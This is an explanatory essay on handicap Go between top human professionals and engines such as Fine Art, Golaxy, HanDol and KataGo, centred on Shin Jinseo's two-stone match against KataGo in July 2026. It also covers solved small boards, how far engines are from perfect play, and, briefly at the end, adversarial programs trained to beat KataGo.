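From 2 May 2018, Golaxy played 30 games as White without komi against top professionals and one amateur, and won them all. That handicap is worth about 7 points, and the streak again gives only a lower limit on the handicap Golaxy could give. Xie Ke, a Chinese 5-dan, then beat it in a game with 20 minutes of main time. Golaxy resigned in a complicated endgame, with Xie threatening to capture one of its groups. One human win in 31 games is compatible with a true human win rate of up to 17%.

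Engines did worse in the slow public games with two stones. On 21 November 2018 Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two hours per player. Fairbairn believed that Li had played the tournament's final the same day and might have been tired, but another contributor disputed this and dated Li's game against Ke to the day before. Uberdude attributed the result to the type of game. Li got the engine into an early, sprawling fight in which he clearly had to keep enough liberties to stay ahead of White's trapped stones, and a human can read that out. Fine Art never got the long, quiet game in which it might have caught up a point at a time.

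Lee Sedol played three games against HanDol in December 2019 to mark his retirement. The Korea Times' *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game* reports that he took two stones on 18 December and won in 92 moves, lost an even game the next day, and lost again with two stones on the 21st. In the first game he captured some of HanDol's stones in a net, a loose enclosure they couldn't escape. According to CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019), he won so easily that he questioned the program's quality.

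*Lee Sedol v HanDol* also expresses surprise. Leela Zero, a public engine modelled on a later AlphaGo, found the net after examining a few thousand positions, far fewer than an engine would normally search in a match, but KataGo overlooked one of Lee's moves in the sequence. By KataGo's estimate, Lee had given up very little of his initial lead before the blunder, so he might have won without it. HanDol wasn't the strongest engine of its time. It had come third in a computer tournament that August, behind Fine Art and Golaxy.

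| Date | Player | Engine | Stones | Komi | Main time | Head start in points (k = 7) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Professionals, including Ke Jie | Fine Art | 2 | 0.5, by one account | – | 20.5 | Engine won 30 of 34 |
| From May 2018 | Top professionals and one amateur | Golaxy | None, Black moves first | 0 | 20 minutes in the game it lost | 7 | Engine won 30, then lost to Xie Ke |
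| 21 November 2018 | Li Qincheng | Fine Art | 2 | 7.5, apparently | 2 hours | 13.5 | Li won |
| 18 December 2019 | Lee Sedol | HanDol | 2 | 7.5 | – | 13.5 | Lee won |
| 21 December 2019 | Lee Sedol | HanDol | 2 | 7.5 | – | 13.5 | Engine won |

The last three rows seem to contradict the first, because the humans won two out of three games despite a smaller head start.

Part of this could be luck. If all 37 two-stone games were equally hard and the six human wins were distributed among them at random, these three games would include two or more of the wins about 6% of the time. That is unlikely, but not so unlikely that it needs another explanation. Other explanations are still plausible, since Li had far more time than online games usually allow, he and Lee had something at stake, and HanDol was a weaker engine. Three games are also too few to give a good estimate of the gap. They are compatible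 with a true human win rate as low as 9%, which on the same S-shaped curve would still put the engines around 30 points ahead.

A three-stone game with a top professional would have helped most, because it would have shown whether the gap was at most about three stones. A search of match reports from 2017 to 2019 found none, though later informal games may exist. After Golaxy's streak, one contributor to Hane's thread asked for such a test, with three stones and full komi, and guessed that top humans would have a good chance of breaking even.

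### AlphaGo's "three stones"

Larger numbers circulated about AlphaGo, but they didn't come from games against professionals. In May 2017 DeepMind said that Master was three stones stronger than the version that had played Lee Sedol. DeepMind warned that this advantage over an older AlphaGo need not carry over to human players. The figure therefore doesn't establish that Master could have given Lee more than three stones, even though the older version had beaten him 4–1.

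The warning is reasonable because an engine that improves by playing against itself gets better at punishing its earlier versions' mistakes, which a human opponent may not make. The older version may also lose its lead too easily. If it is designed to maximize its chance of winning and not its margin, it will give away points while it is ahead, as Crazy Stone did against Yoda, until the stronger engine has nearly caught up. Tencent had a similar result in November 2017, when Fine Art gave two stones to its version from that March. According to pookpooi, the aim was to show an improvement of two stones in eight months. This was a single game, and it has the same weakness as evidence about humans.

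The figure of four stones comes from an anecdote. After Ke lost to Fine Art in January 2018, Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones in the match with Lee, wrote that he had lost slow games to Master even with four stones. Huang was a strong amateur, and a player two stones below the top professionals would need about four stones against an engine that gives those professionals two. Huang's losses are therefore what one would expect from the gap Ke had described.

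### Why early engines were bad at giving stones

All of these results measure an engine's skill at playing from behind as well as its overall strength. Most engines before 2019 had little preparation for playing from behind, because they were typically trained at a single komi. Morawiecki (2017), in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, noticed that Zen put its chance of winning at 84% late in a game in which it was already two or three points behind. Hideki Kato of the Zen team replied the same year that Zen's value network, the part that estimates this chance, had been trained only with Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5. A change of rules and one point of komi apparently misled the network, and a head start of 20 points is much further from what it was trained on.

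The bigger difficulty was that the engines chose moves only by the chance of winning. Uberdude reported that before the first move of a two-stone game with a komi of 7.5, ELF OpenGo estimated White's chance of winning at 0.4% and Leela Zero estimated it at 12%. Engines usually resign once their chance drops below 5 or 10%, so ELF OpenGo with normal settings would have resigned immediately. He inferred from Fine Art's games on Fox that it instead resigned if it hadn't made enough progress by about move 100.

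An engine that plays on when far behind has trouble telling moves apart. In the formula that Morandin and colleagues used for SAI, the effect of one point on the chance of winning p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even game and 0.004 when p is 0.4%. A move that gains a point therefore changes the estimate about 63 times less than in an even game, and the network's errors can easily hide the change. Smith (2019) suggested in *Human vs AI handicap go* that this might explain HanDol's blunder against Lee, as the engine may already have rated the game as lost.

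The 0.4% estimate also assumes an opponent as strong as the engine, so it doesn't measure White's chance against a professional. Fine Art won 30 of 34 games against professionals from starting positions that such a network would have evaluated as hopeless.

More practice games with handicap stones don't solve this by themselves. A contributor to the thread on Li's game explained that when an engine plays both sides equally well, White loses nearly every game, and the engine learns little about which moves give a weaker opponent trouble. Another thought that two stones with full komi was still close enough to an ordinary game in which White has misplayed a corner, but that a third stone would cause more trouble.

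Programmers first worked around the problem with a false komi. The engine chooses moves as if White received enough extra points to make the game even, and it lowers the false komi as White catches up. This makes the differences between moves visible again. The drawback, as Smith noted, is that the engine chooses moves for the wrong komi, so it may play for a safe result that wins with the false komi but loses with the real one.

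A better solution is to train one network for many values of komi, as the makers of SAI and some other engines did. Golaxy's developers took a related approach. *Golaxy Brief Introduction* explains that they trained the engine on different komi and board sizes, and that it optimizes both points and the chance of winning so that it doesn't give points back when it is far ahead.

KataGo, first released in 2019, made these ideas standard. Its network learned from games with varied komi and predicts both the final score and the chance of winning, and its search gives some weight to each. If one move leaves White 15 points behind and another leaves it 18 behind, KataGo can choose the first even when White has almost no chance of winning after either. So it can keep playing sensible moves from a losing position and gain points when the opponent makes mistakes. But its search still evaluates moves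 as if Black will reply about as well as KataGo would. A move that is slightly worse in theory but very hard for a human to answer may be White's best chance in a handicap game, yet the search counts it only as a loss of points.

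## What happened when Shin Jinseo took two stones from KataGo in July 2026?

Shin Jinseo lost his first game against KataGo by resignation and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The games took place on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026 in a television studio in Seoul. Shin had hours to think and a good reason to prepare, whereas most two-stone games between professionals and engines are casual games on online servers.

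### The conditions

The Korean media group Hankyung hosted the match to mark ten years since Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. There was a proposal for Shin to play AlphaGo when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, visited Korea in April, but Google opposed it, according to *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026).

Shin chose the handicap. He said that beating an engine in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth trying. Using the values from the first section, his view implies a gap of less than about 32 points, and probably not far from 19. His opinion deserves some weight because KataGo is the engine Korean professionals train with most, and his experience with it went far beyond three games.

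The match was to run for three games whatever the score. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million per win, for a total of 250 million won. Winning two games also earned him a Genesis G90 car.

Shin had five hours per game, after which he would have had to play each move within 30 seconds. KataGo had no overall limit but had to move within 20 seconds, and 羊城晚报 reports that it had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. The American Go teacher Nate Morse explains in an interview with Lantz, in *go lives*, that KataGo received a komi of half a point. Shin therefore started with nearly the full value of two stones. KataGo's estimate was 18.5 points, and in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a video course on the match by Efimenko (2026), a student got 19 from his engine. Efimenko says the stones and the extra time were together meant to give both sides roughly equal chances.

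The hardware is less certain. 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, called KataGo the highest-specification Go AI in existence. According to unofficial figures from commenters online, it ran the strongest available network on three or four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. One commenter estimated that this allowed more than 100,000 visits in 20 seconds.

### Game one: an odd opening move

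Shin resigned after 245 moves. An article published that evening was headlined *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* ("Ten years after Lee Sedol… the wall of AI that even Shin Jinseo could not get past") (이, 2026).

The trouble began on what Morse counts as move 3, when KataGo approached a corner from unusually far away. The move resembles those KataGo plays in handicap mode, a setting for games against weaker opponents. During training, KataGo plays some games against a copy of itself that gets fewer visits. In Morse's example, one side has 800 and the other 50, a factor of 16, or four doublings. The side with more visits learns to choose aggressive moves that a shallower search can't answer. In a handicap game, the operator can tell KataGo to play as if it had such an advantage.

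Morse says the organisers had turned some of these features down for this match. He thinks the move would have been extremely unlikely without them, though possible because KataGo's search is slightly random. Nothing published about the match shows whether the mode was on in the first game and off later. If it was, Shin did not face the same opponent in all three games.

Whatever the reason for the move, it affected Shin's play. According to Morse's account of a later interview, Shin concluded that KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it, so he invaded the centre and started a fight that he lost. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* says he counterattacked early and does not mention a defensive phase, but both accounts say he lost in a fight.

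According to 羊城晚报, such fights are hard for a human even before the reading starts. When an engine attacks or leaves a weak group of its own undefended, a professional is almost certain that it has an answer ready, and this belief affects both his nerves and his choice of moves.

### Game two: filling a corner from memory

Shin changed his approach for the second game and steered into the "flying knife", one of the longest known joseki. A joseki is a series of moves in one corner that study has shown to be about equal for both sides. Most are short, but some variations of the flying knife run to around fifty moves and fill about a quarter of the board.

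A long joseki helps the player who is ahead. Suppose Shin normally loses about 20 points to KataGo over 120 moves, or a sixth of a point per move. If he plays 25 moves from memory, and they are the moves KataGo would have recommended, he saves about 4 points. Afterwards his lead is still nearly intact, and there are fewer places on the board for a large fight to start.

KataGo could have avoided this. Morse suggests that it went into the sequence because the complications looked hard for an opponent to get through, and that it could not allow for a human who had memorised the answers. His explanation fits handicap mode better than the normal settings, under which KataGo doesn't look for moves that are hard for a weaker player. A simpler explanation is that KataGo played the joseki because its moves were the best available against strong replies. A human giving two stones might have given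 up a fraction of a point to leave the corner early and keep the game open.

The plan alone was not enough to win Shin the game. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and his estimated chance of winning wavered. He told reporters afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing, but had calmed himself and found the right move. Morse believes no human had survived a fight like this against such a strong engine before. Shin then played an accurate endgame and won by 4.5 points.

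羊城晚报 reports that the game lasted 299 moves, while 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports 290. Both report the same score and a playing time of about four hours and 50 minutes, so the discrepancy doesn't affect any estimate of the gap.

### Game three: spending the lead

KataGo opened the third game differently, with an ordinary move near the upper left corner. 信報 describes a calm opening and a territorial contest without heavy fighting. Shin won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credited his strategy of avoiding fights and playing for territory. He made one limited attack, around move 80 according to Live in the Future.

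Morse found no move in this game that he would call a mistake. Shin's lead shrank slowly, and Morse thinks Shin often intended this, giving up points to simplify the rest of the game.

An invented example shows why this can be correct play. Suppose a player leads by 15 points with 80 moves of his own left, and loses an average of 0.2 points per move to the engine. He will lose 16 points over those moves and the game by one. If he instead settles a large area in a way that loses 2 points but removes 25 of his remaining decisions, he will lead by 13, lose another 11, and win by 2. An engine reviewing the game would record the settling move as a 2-point error. The calculation leaves out the largest benefit of settling the area, which is that no fight there can then lose him 20 points at once.

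The difficulty is judging how much of the lead to give up. Shin was also losing some of his lead through small errors he did not notice, so he had to keep enough of it to cover them. In an interview the next day with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, he said, apparently about this game, that he had felt sure of winning before move 100 because he no longer expected the territories to change much.

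Why simplifying works against KataGo depends on what KataGo is better at. Live in the Future assumes that KataGo's main advantage is calculation, which matters most in fights. Morse thinks Shin read ahead better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage is judgement. A human can read out two lines of play correctly and still not know which leaves him 9 points ahead and which 7. A simpler board should help the human on either view, since it requires less calculation and fewer close judgements. But if Morse is right, avoiding fights should help less than ending the game sooner. Shin did both, so the match doesn't show which explanation is correct.

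### What the scores say about the gap

Subtracting the final margin from Shin's initial lead gives the number of points KataGo made up:

| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo made up, starting from 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | At least 18.5, presumably more |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 299 or 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

Morse doesn't believe that the last row shows the true gap. He notes that a loss of only 7 points would mean Shin could have had a close game with no handicap beyond moving first without komi, which is worth about 7 points.

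He is right not to, because both players would have played differently if Shin's lead had been smaller. Shin could not have safely given up points to keep the game simple if he had started 7 points ahead. KataGo would have been playing a nearly even game, where its estimates of the chance of winning distinguish good moves from bad ones much better.

Margins can mislead in either direction. Shin gave up some of the 7 points deliberately, so he lost fewer than 7 unintentionally. But KataGo was playing without its handicap mode and may have gained less than it could have. Morse says that professionals who beat Fine Art with two stones usually win by half a point or a point and a half, and that he knows of no win by as much as 11.5. He attributes Shin's margin to KataGo's restrained settings.

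The resignation also left no final score, so averaging the two known margins gives a gap of 10.5 points but omits the game in which KataGo did best. Counting that first game at its minimum margin of 18.5 points raises the average to about 13. The long-run average is still very uncertain, because there are only three margins and they vary widely (18.5, 14 and 7). The usual 95% range around that 13 runs from just below zero to 28 points.

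Live in the Future interprets the falling sequence as a sign that the gap depends on style, with KataGo far ahead when Shin fights and only slightly ahead when he plays quietly. This is plausible, and Shin believes something similar. But chance alone would put three different numbers in descending order one time in six, and the essay acknowledges that testing the idea properly would take about 30 games.

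Wins and losses avoid the difficulties with margins but contain even less information. By the method used for the earlier engines, Shin's two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate from about 9% to 99%. On the S-shaped curve that relates points to win rates, a player who wins 9% of games is 14 to 19 points short of an even match. Adding the head start of about 19 points gives an upper limit on the gap of 33 to 38 points, or slightly more than three stones. The lower limit is useless because it would make Shin stronger than KataGo.

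If Shin's true win rate were two in three, the gap would be 13 to 15 points, or about a stone and a half. That is roughly half the estimate for Ke Jie and the other professionals who faced Fine Art in January 2018. However, the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the 2018 games were fast online games.

### Why did Shin do better than players online?

Morse says that Fine Art still gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the Fox server, with a minute per move, and that it wins about 90% of these games, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best players. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. If it had been 20%, he would have had about a 10% chance of doing so. He may be much better than the other professionals, and Morse considers him the strongest human player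 in history by a clear margin.

However, humans have done surprisingly well in all the public two-stone matches. Shin's match, Li Qincheng's win over Fine Art and Lee Sedol's one win in two games against HanDol add up to four human wins in six games, compared with four in 34 in the online games of January 2018. If all 40 games had been equally hard, four or more of the eight human wins would fall in the six public games by chance only about 1% of the time. Before Shin's match, the same calculation gave 6%. Li and Lee also appear to have had a smaller head start than the online players, which makes luck an even less likely explanation.

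So something about public matches probably favours the human. It could be the slower games, the preparation, or the particular engines and settings. Only the last explanation would mean that the matches understate how far ahead the best engines are.

Shin thought for longer, but not by as much as the rules allowed. KataGo made about 150 moves in game two in at most 50 minutes, which leaves about four hours for Shin, or a little over a minute and a half per move. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* puts the last game at three hours. If so, Shin used less than half of his allowance and averaged about a minute and a quarter per move, hardly slower than Fox's limit. A long game still helps the player, who can spend twenty minutes on the move that decides a fight and a few seconds on an obvious reply.

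### Was KataGo at full strength?

Critics of the result point to the 20-second limit and the ban on computing during Shin's turns. Without the ban, KataGo could have had up to four more hours in game two, nearly five times its actual thinking time, though it would have spent part of that analyzing replies Shin never played.

It is unclear how much the extra time would have helped KataGo. An engine gains less from each additional doubling of visits, and the commenter who estimated 100,000 visits considered anything above 10,000 more than enough for KataGo's current networks. That view is reasonable for quiet positions, where the best moves differ by a fraction of a point, but less convincing for a complicated fight. According to Morse, people who ran KataGo at home for longer during game two got some different moves in the late fighting, where Shin thought he might be losing. One changed move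 there could have reversed the result.

The settings may have mattered more than the time. KataGo has a handicap mode that comes from special training for handicap games, but the organisers didn't use it fully. That is a better objection than the common but not quite accurate claim that KataGo has no such training. Morse thinks that with the mode on, KataGo would have made the fight in game two harder and could have won. Shin noticed the same weakness. He told The Korea Economic Daily, as relayed by Live in the Future, that the engine is too perfect because it won't gamble to turn the game around even when it falls behind.

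Handicap mode may not help, though. It prepares KataGo for an opponent who plays like KataGo with fewer visits, but a human professional makes different mistakes. If the strange move in game one came from this mode, the mode helped mainly by unsettling Shin, and it might help less against a player who expected such a move.

Another complaint is about Shin, who won by avoiding the open, complicated play at which engines are best. This is a weak objection to the result, because simplifying when ahead is ordinary good play, and preventing it is part of the stronger player's task in a handicap game. Shin also didn't use the best-known trick against KataGo. Researchers had earlier found that it misjudged certain groups that surround other groups, and even amateurs could beat it by exploiting this. Morse says that further training has largely fixed the flaw and that it played no part in Shin's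 wins.

The complaint does affect how widely the number applies. Shin had five hours, a prepared plan and a lead to protect, while KataGo played at 20 seconds per move with its handicap features turned down. Shin would probably have needed more stones if KataGo had been given more time or full handicap mode, or if both sides had played at a minute per move.

### Was it a first?

Most claims that the match was unprecedented were too broad. Ke Jie, the leading player of his day, had taken two stones from Fine Art in January 2018, though online and with less publicity. This contradicts 이's preview, which described Shin's match as the first time the best human would take two stones from an AI. Shin also wasn't the first professional to beat a superhuman engine with two stones, because Li and Lee had already done so.

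After game two, 천 made the narrower claim that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. That may well be true, because KataGo had rarely, if ever, played a professional under official conditions. PC Gamer later wrote that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July, but he had already beaten it two days earlier, and amateurs had beaten it before that by exploiting its blind spot.

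Shin appears to be the first professional to win a multi-game match with two stones against an engine that no human can beat on even terms. Lee lost his series to HanDol 2–1, and one of those games was even. Li played only one game.

### What Shin said, and plans for a rematch

The day after the match, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) presented the result as a renewed sign of human possibility ten years after the shock of AlphaGo. Shin was more cautious, telling 김 that he did not think he had beaten AI but was now convinced that the gap can be narrowed. He said that games without a handicap were still too hard and that a human at his best could barely hold on in one.

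Shin said he had accepted the match as a challenger and the engine had felt like a wall, but he grew more confident while preparing. After his heavy defeat in game one, he hoped for one win instead of three. He said that copying the engine's moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he did better when he built positions in his own style.

Hong Beom-jun, the head of one of the sponsors, announced plans to hold the event again in 2027 and said the organisers wanted to make the conditions more even, according to Live in the Future. Morse heard at the US Go Congress that the sponsors hope to hold it every year against whoever is then the top-ranked human. Morse expects the next handicap to stay at two stones, with KataGo allowed to compute on its opponent's time and use handicap mode.

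Morse thinks that if Shin won again, the organisers might remove the stones, let him play Black without komi, and return KataGo to its weaker settings. That would cut the head start from about 19 points to 6 or 7 and change the engine at the same time, so a loss would leave the handicaps in between untested. Efimenko's student suggested replacing the stones with 19 points of komi for Black on an empty board. The organisers could then adjust the komi by a few points after each game, as SAI's opponents did in 2019, without changing KataGo's settings.

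## How far are the engines from perfect play?

Handicap matches can't measure how far the engines are from perfect play, because a perfect opponent exists only for very small boards and some artificial endgames. The evidence for the full board is indirect. New versions of an engine keep beating the old ones, and some much weaker programs can beat the best engines. These results prove that engines make mistakes, but it is harder to tell how many points those mistakes lose.

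### Solved boards

Solving a board means proving its value, which is Black's winning margin before komi when both sides play perfectly. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, explain that this usually takes two proofs. The 4 by 4 board has a value of 2, so one proof must show that Black can win with a komi of 1.5, and the other that White can win with a komi of 2.5. Each proof needs only one good move for the winner in each position, but it must cover every legal reply by the loser.

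In 2003 Erik van der Werf and two colleagues solved the 5 by 5 board with a program called MIGOS. Black starts in the centre and wins all 25 points. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, by van der Werf and Winands, reports that an improved version had solved most boards with up to 30 intersections by 2009. On the 5 by 6 board, Black wins by only 4 points, because the extra row gives White enough room for a living group.

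These proofs exposed several mistakes in published human analysis. Human experts had thought that Black wins by 5 points on the 3 by 7 board. MIGOS gets the same result when it searches 23 moves ahead, and the result does not change until it searches 39 moves ahead and finds that Black can kill all of White's stones and win by 21. An evaluation can therefore stay the same through much deeper search and still be 16 points wrong.

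The value of a board can also depend on how the rules treat repetition. The basic ko rule stops a player from immediately retaking a stone if that would restore the previous position, and a stricter rule, superko, forbids recreating any earlier position. Kharma and Schintke found that the 4 by 7 board is worth 28 points to Black under the basic rule but only 12 under superko. Their solver solves the 5 by 5 board under superko in 16 minutes, while the previous best program took more than five hours. It also solved eleven boards that no one had solved under any rules, all with at most 30 intersections.

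Progress is slow because the work grows quickly with board size. MIGOS examined about 600 million positions to solve 5 by 5, and 214 billion for only the first of the two proofs for 5 by 6. Five more intersections multiplied the work by about 350, a factor of a little over three per intersection. Van der Werf and Winands expected someone to solve 6 by 6 within five years, but 17 years later the largest solved board still had 30 intersections.

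Even if each extra intersection only doubled the work, solving the full board would take about 10¹⁰⁰ times as much work as solving 5 by 6. At that rate, a solver 20 times faster, like Kharma and Schintke's, gains about four intersections. Exhaustive proof is therefore not a realistic way to find the value of the 19 by 19 board.

On the full board, White cannot have a winning strategy without komi, because Black could pass on the first move and use that strategy instead. This proves only that the fair komi is not negative, whereas the engines' estimate is 6 or 7 points.

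### From 7 by 7 to 9 by 9

The value of the 7 by 7 board is generally accepted but has not been proven. In a 2015 mailing list post, *7x7 Go is weakly solved*, Aja Huang reported that Li Zhe, a Chinese 7-dan professional, had found perfect play from the empty board, with Black winning by 9 points. Van der Werf asked what was new and replied that the result agreed with human solutions going back to 1989.

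KataGo reached the same value in 2021, under area scoring, by building an opening book, which is a tree of analysed positions. According to KataGo's page on its opening books, the engine first finds its preferred move in each position, then bans that move and searches the others. This forces it to examine moves it would normally ignore. The main lines of the 7 by 7 book hardly changed while the book grew fiftyfold, which suggests they are right. But the human solution for 3 by 7 also looked stable, and lightvector wrote in *KataGo 7x7 Opening Books* that a rigorous proof for 7 by 7 was probably still far out of reach.

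The closest thing to a proof is for a simplified game, Killall-Go, in which Black starts with two stones and has to kill everything White plays. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes the best solver for the 7 by 7 version, which had solved 16 selected three-move openings. The solver uses a neural network to estimate how much work each proof will take, so it can try the ones that need the least work first.

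| Board | Black's margin, area scoring | Proved? | Human analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | Yes | – |
| 3 × 7 | 21 | Yes | 5 |
| 4 × 6 | 8 | Yes | 1 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | Yes | – |
| 4 × 7 | 28, or 12 under superko | Yes | 4 |
| 5 × 6 | 4 | Yes | 0 or 2 |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | No | – |
| 7 × 7 | 9 | No | 9 |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | No | – |
| 9 × 9 | 7 | No | – |

On larger boards, deeper analysis has overturned some of KataGo's evaluations. During the building of the 8 by 8 book, KataGo rated some lines as exactly even after millions of visits, but further search showed that they lose. In February 2026 its developers enlarged the 9 by 9 books by about 70%, and several lines changed from drawn to won or lost, or the reverse. These books use the fair komi, so each such change means that the old evaluation was wrong by at least a point.

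KataGo's general networks weren't good enough to build the 9 by 9 books. The developers spent months on a first attempt in 2023, then trained a network for 9 by 9 alone. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the training positions included large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged. Three months of training on a few home graphics cards produced a far stronger 9 by 9 player. The general networks were already superhuman on the full board at the time, but they still had considerable room to improve on a board less than a quarter of its size.

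### KataGo against an exact solver

Some positions on a 19 by 19 board can be solved exactly, provided the players have between them secured most of it and the remaining fights don't affect each other. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 such endgame puzzles from a mathematics book. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play.

A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without any search and in 74% with 100 visits. With more search, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle KataGo preferred a winning move after about 1,600 visits and then switched to a losing one. In another it never settled on the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits.

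Husna and Müller also made an easier set by playing some of the puzzles out perfectly and collecting the positions along the way. KataGo chose a winning move in 98% of them with 100 visits. When it played such positions to the end against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 91% of games. One mistake is enough to lose, so a small error rate per move adds up over a game.

The puzzles are deliberately hard. The winning margin is half a point, so a losing move may give away no more than one point. The puzzles show that KataGo sometimes misses the last point in an endgame, which would rarely matter in a game with two handicap stones. They don't test the opening or the middle game, where single mistakes can be much larger.

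*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes a superhuman player, which beats people and strong programs, from a perfect player, which chooses an optimal move in every legal position. The difference can be large, as it was in the board game awari. Husna and Müller recall that when researchers solved awari in 2002, they found that the two best programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, chose correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time.

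### Newer networks and longer searches

If an engine already played perfectly, no later version could score more than 50% against it in a match with alternating colors. KataGo's later versions have done much better than that. According to KataGo's project page, its third official run ended in June 2020 more than 700 Elo points above the run from a year earlier, a lead that means winning about 98% of games.

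KataGo's current training run began in November 2020 and is still producing stronger networks. In early July 2026, shortly before the match with Shin, its training page listed 944 networks and 95.3 million training games, and the strongest network dated from April. By mid-November there were 958 networks and 106.3 million games, and the strongest network was a transformer, the type used in language models. If Shin played the strongest network available in July, as unofficial reports claim, KataGo had a stronger one four months later.

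Most of the recent improvement presumably comes from the change of network rather than from more games. A contributor to *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* advised plotting Elo against the logarithm of the training data, so that each doubling of the data counts the same. On that scale, the new games from July to November amount to only about a sixth of a doubling. The improvement may not be complete, since the developers reported in September that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training.

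More thinking time also still helps. According to an estimate on KataGo's page, doubling the engine's speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points, enough to win 70% to 81% of games against the slower version. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) compared KataGo's first choice without search to its choice after 400 visits, in positions from the middle of strong amateur games. The two agreed 74% of the time, so search changed the engine's choice in the other 26%. That 26% is not an error rate, because many positions have several equally good moves.

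### Are the gains shrinking in points?

KataGo's training page reports progress in Elo, but the number of points an Elo difference represents depends on the players' level. In a thread that includes lightvector (2020), *Strength as error distribution*, gennan estimated how much Elo one point was worth for the KataGo of that year. At a komi of 7.5, the engine gave Black a 44% chance of winning on the empty board and 6.2% if Black passed. That drop equals 430 Elo, and a pass loses about 14 points, so one point was worth about 30 Elo. lightvector added that the figure applied to KataGo at roughly 300 to 400 visits.

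A point is worth less Elo among human players than among engines. In another 2020 thread, *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, gennan calculated from European tournament records that one stone is worth about 100 Elo around amateur 1-dan and 200 around 7-dan. Stronger players are more consistent, so a small advantage in points decides more of their games. The same gain in Elo therefore corresponds to fewer points as players get stronger.

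At gennan's rate for KataGo, doubling the engine's speed would be worth 5 to 8 points. But that rate is for a few hundred visits. KataGo may have had 100,000 visits against Shin, and doubling from there should be worth less.

Uberdude imagined a series of engines, each of which beats the last 100–0. The first improvement is worth 2 points, the next 1.5, then 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The match scores are all the same, yet the engines may be approaching a limit only a few points away. Spight objected that the later 100–0 scores were impossible. Under area scoring the margin nearly always changes in steps of two, so an engine that is less than 2 points better on average must lose some games. His objection rules out those perfect scores, but the gains could still shrink in this way while each new engine won most of its games against the last.

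moha, in the same thread, tried to calculate how much Elo the last points could be worth. Suppose that a player ties half of the games against a perfect opponent at the fair komi and loses the other half by one point. The player scores 25%, which is about 200 Elo below perfection, and loses half a point per game on average. One point then equals about 400 Elo. moha expected each earlier step of 200 Elo to cover more points than this last one, which would make 400 the maximum. By that rule, gennan worked out, an engine one stone below perfect play would be at most 5,600 Elo below it.

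lightvector doubted the maximum. A chess game has only three possible results, so the same reasoning would limit the whole range of chess strength to 800 Elo, and the real range is far wider. Players can make moves that lose nothing in theory but make a later, real mistake more likely. A better player can profit from many such moves in the contest for a single point. The last few points in Go could therefore be worth well over 400 Elo each, and an engine's rating could rise by thousands while its play improved by only a few points.

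An engine's distance from perfect play depends on how quickly the gain from each doubling of visits shrinks, which nobody has measured. If the next doubling gains 2 points and each later one gains half as much as the one before, all further doublings together add 4 points. If each gains 80% as much, the total is 10 points, and at 90% it is 20. These starting figures are invented, but they show that an engine making steady progress in Elo could be a third of a stone from perfect play or a stone and a half. Without measurements to go on, gennan assumed a gap of one stone for Leela Zero in 2020, and moha thought perfect play was unlikely to be more than a few stones above the best engines.

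A better test would match new networks against old ones and adjust the komi until the games were even, as SAI's developers did on the 9 by 9 board. Adding up the errors in engines' games is less useful. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) counted moves that KataGo rated as losing points, and by that count other engines made more than four times as many errors as human professionals. The engines' totals were higher because they often gave up points to take a safe win and played on in hopeless positions where a human would have resigned, not because they played worse. The count also leaves out the mistakes that KataGo can't detect, which are the ones that separate it from perfect play.

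### Programs trained to beat KataGo

The clearest evidence that engines make large mistakes comes from opponents built to cause them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Ordinary engines learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. While searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, the researchers matched it against stronger versions that searched more.

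Their first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to end the game by passing while the adversary was still ahead on a literal count of the board. It won 99.9% of its games, but only against KataGo with little or no search, and preventing KataGo from passing too early stopped it.

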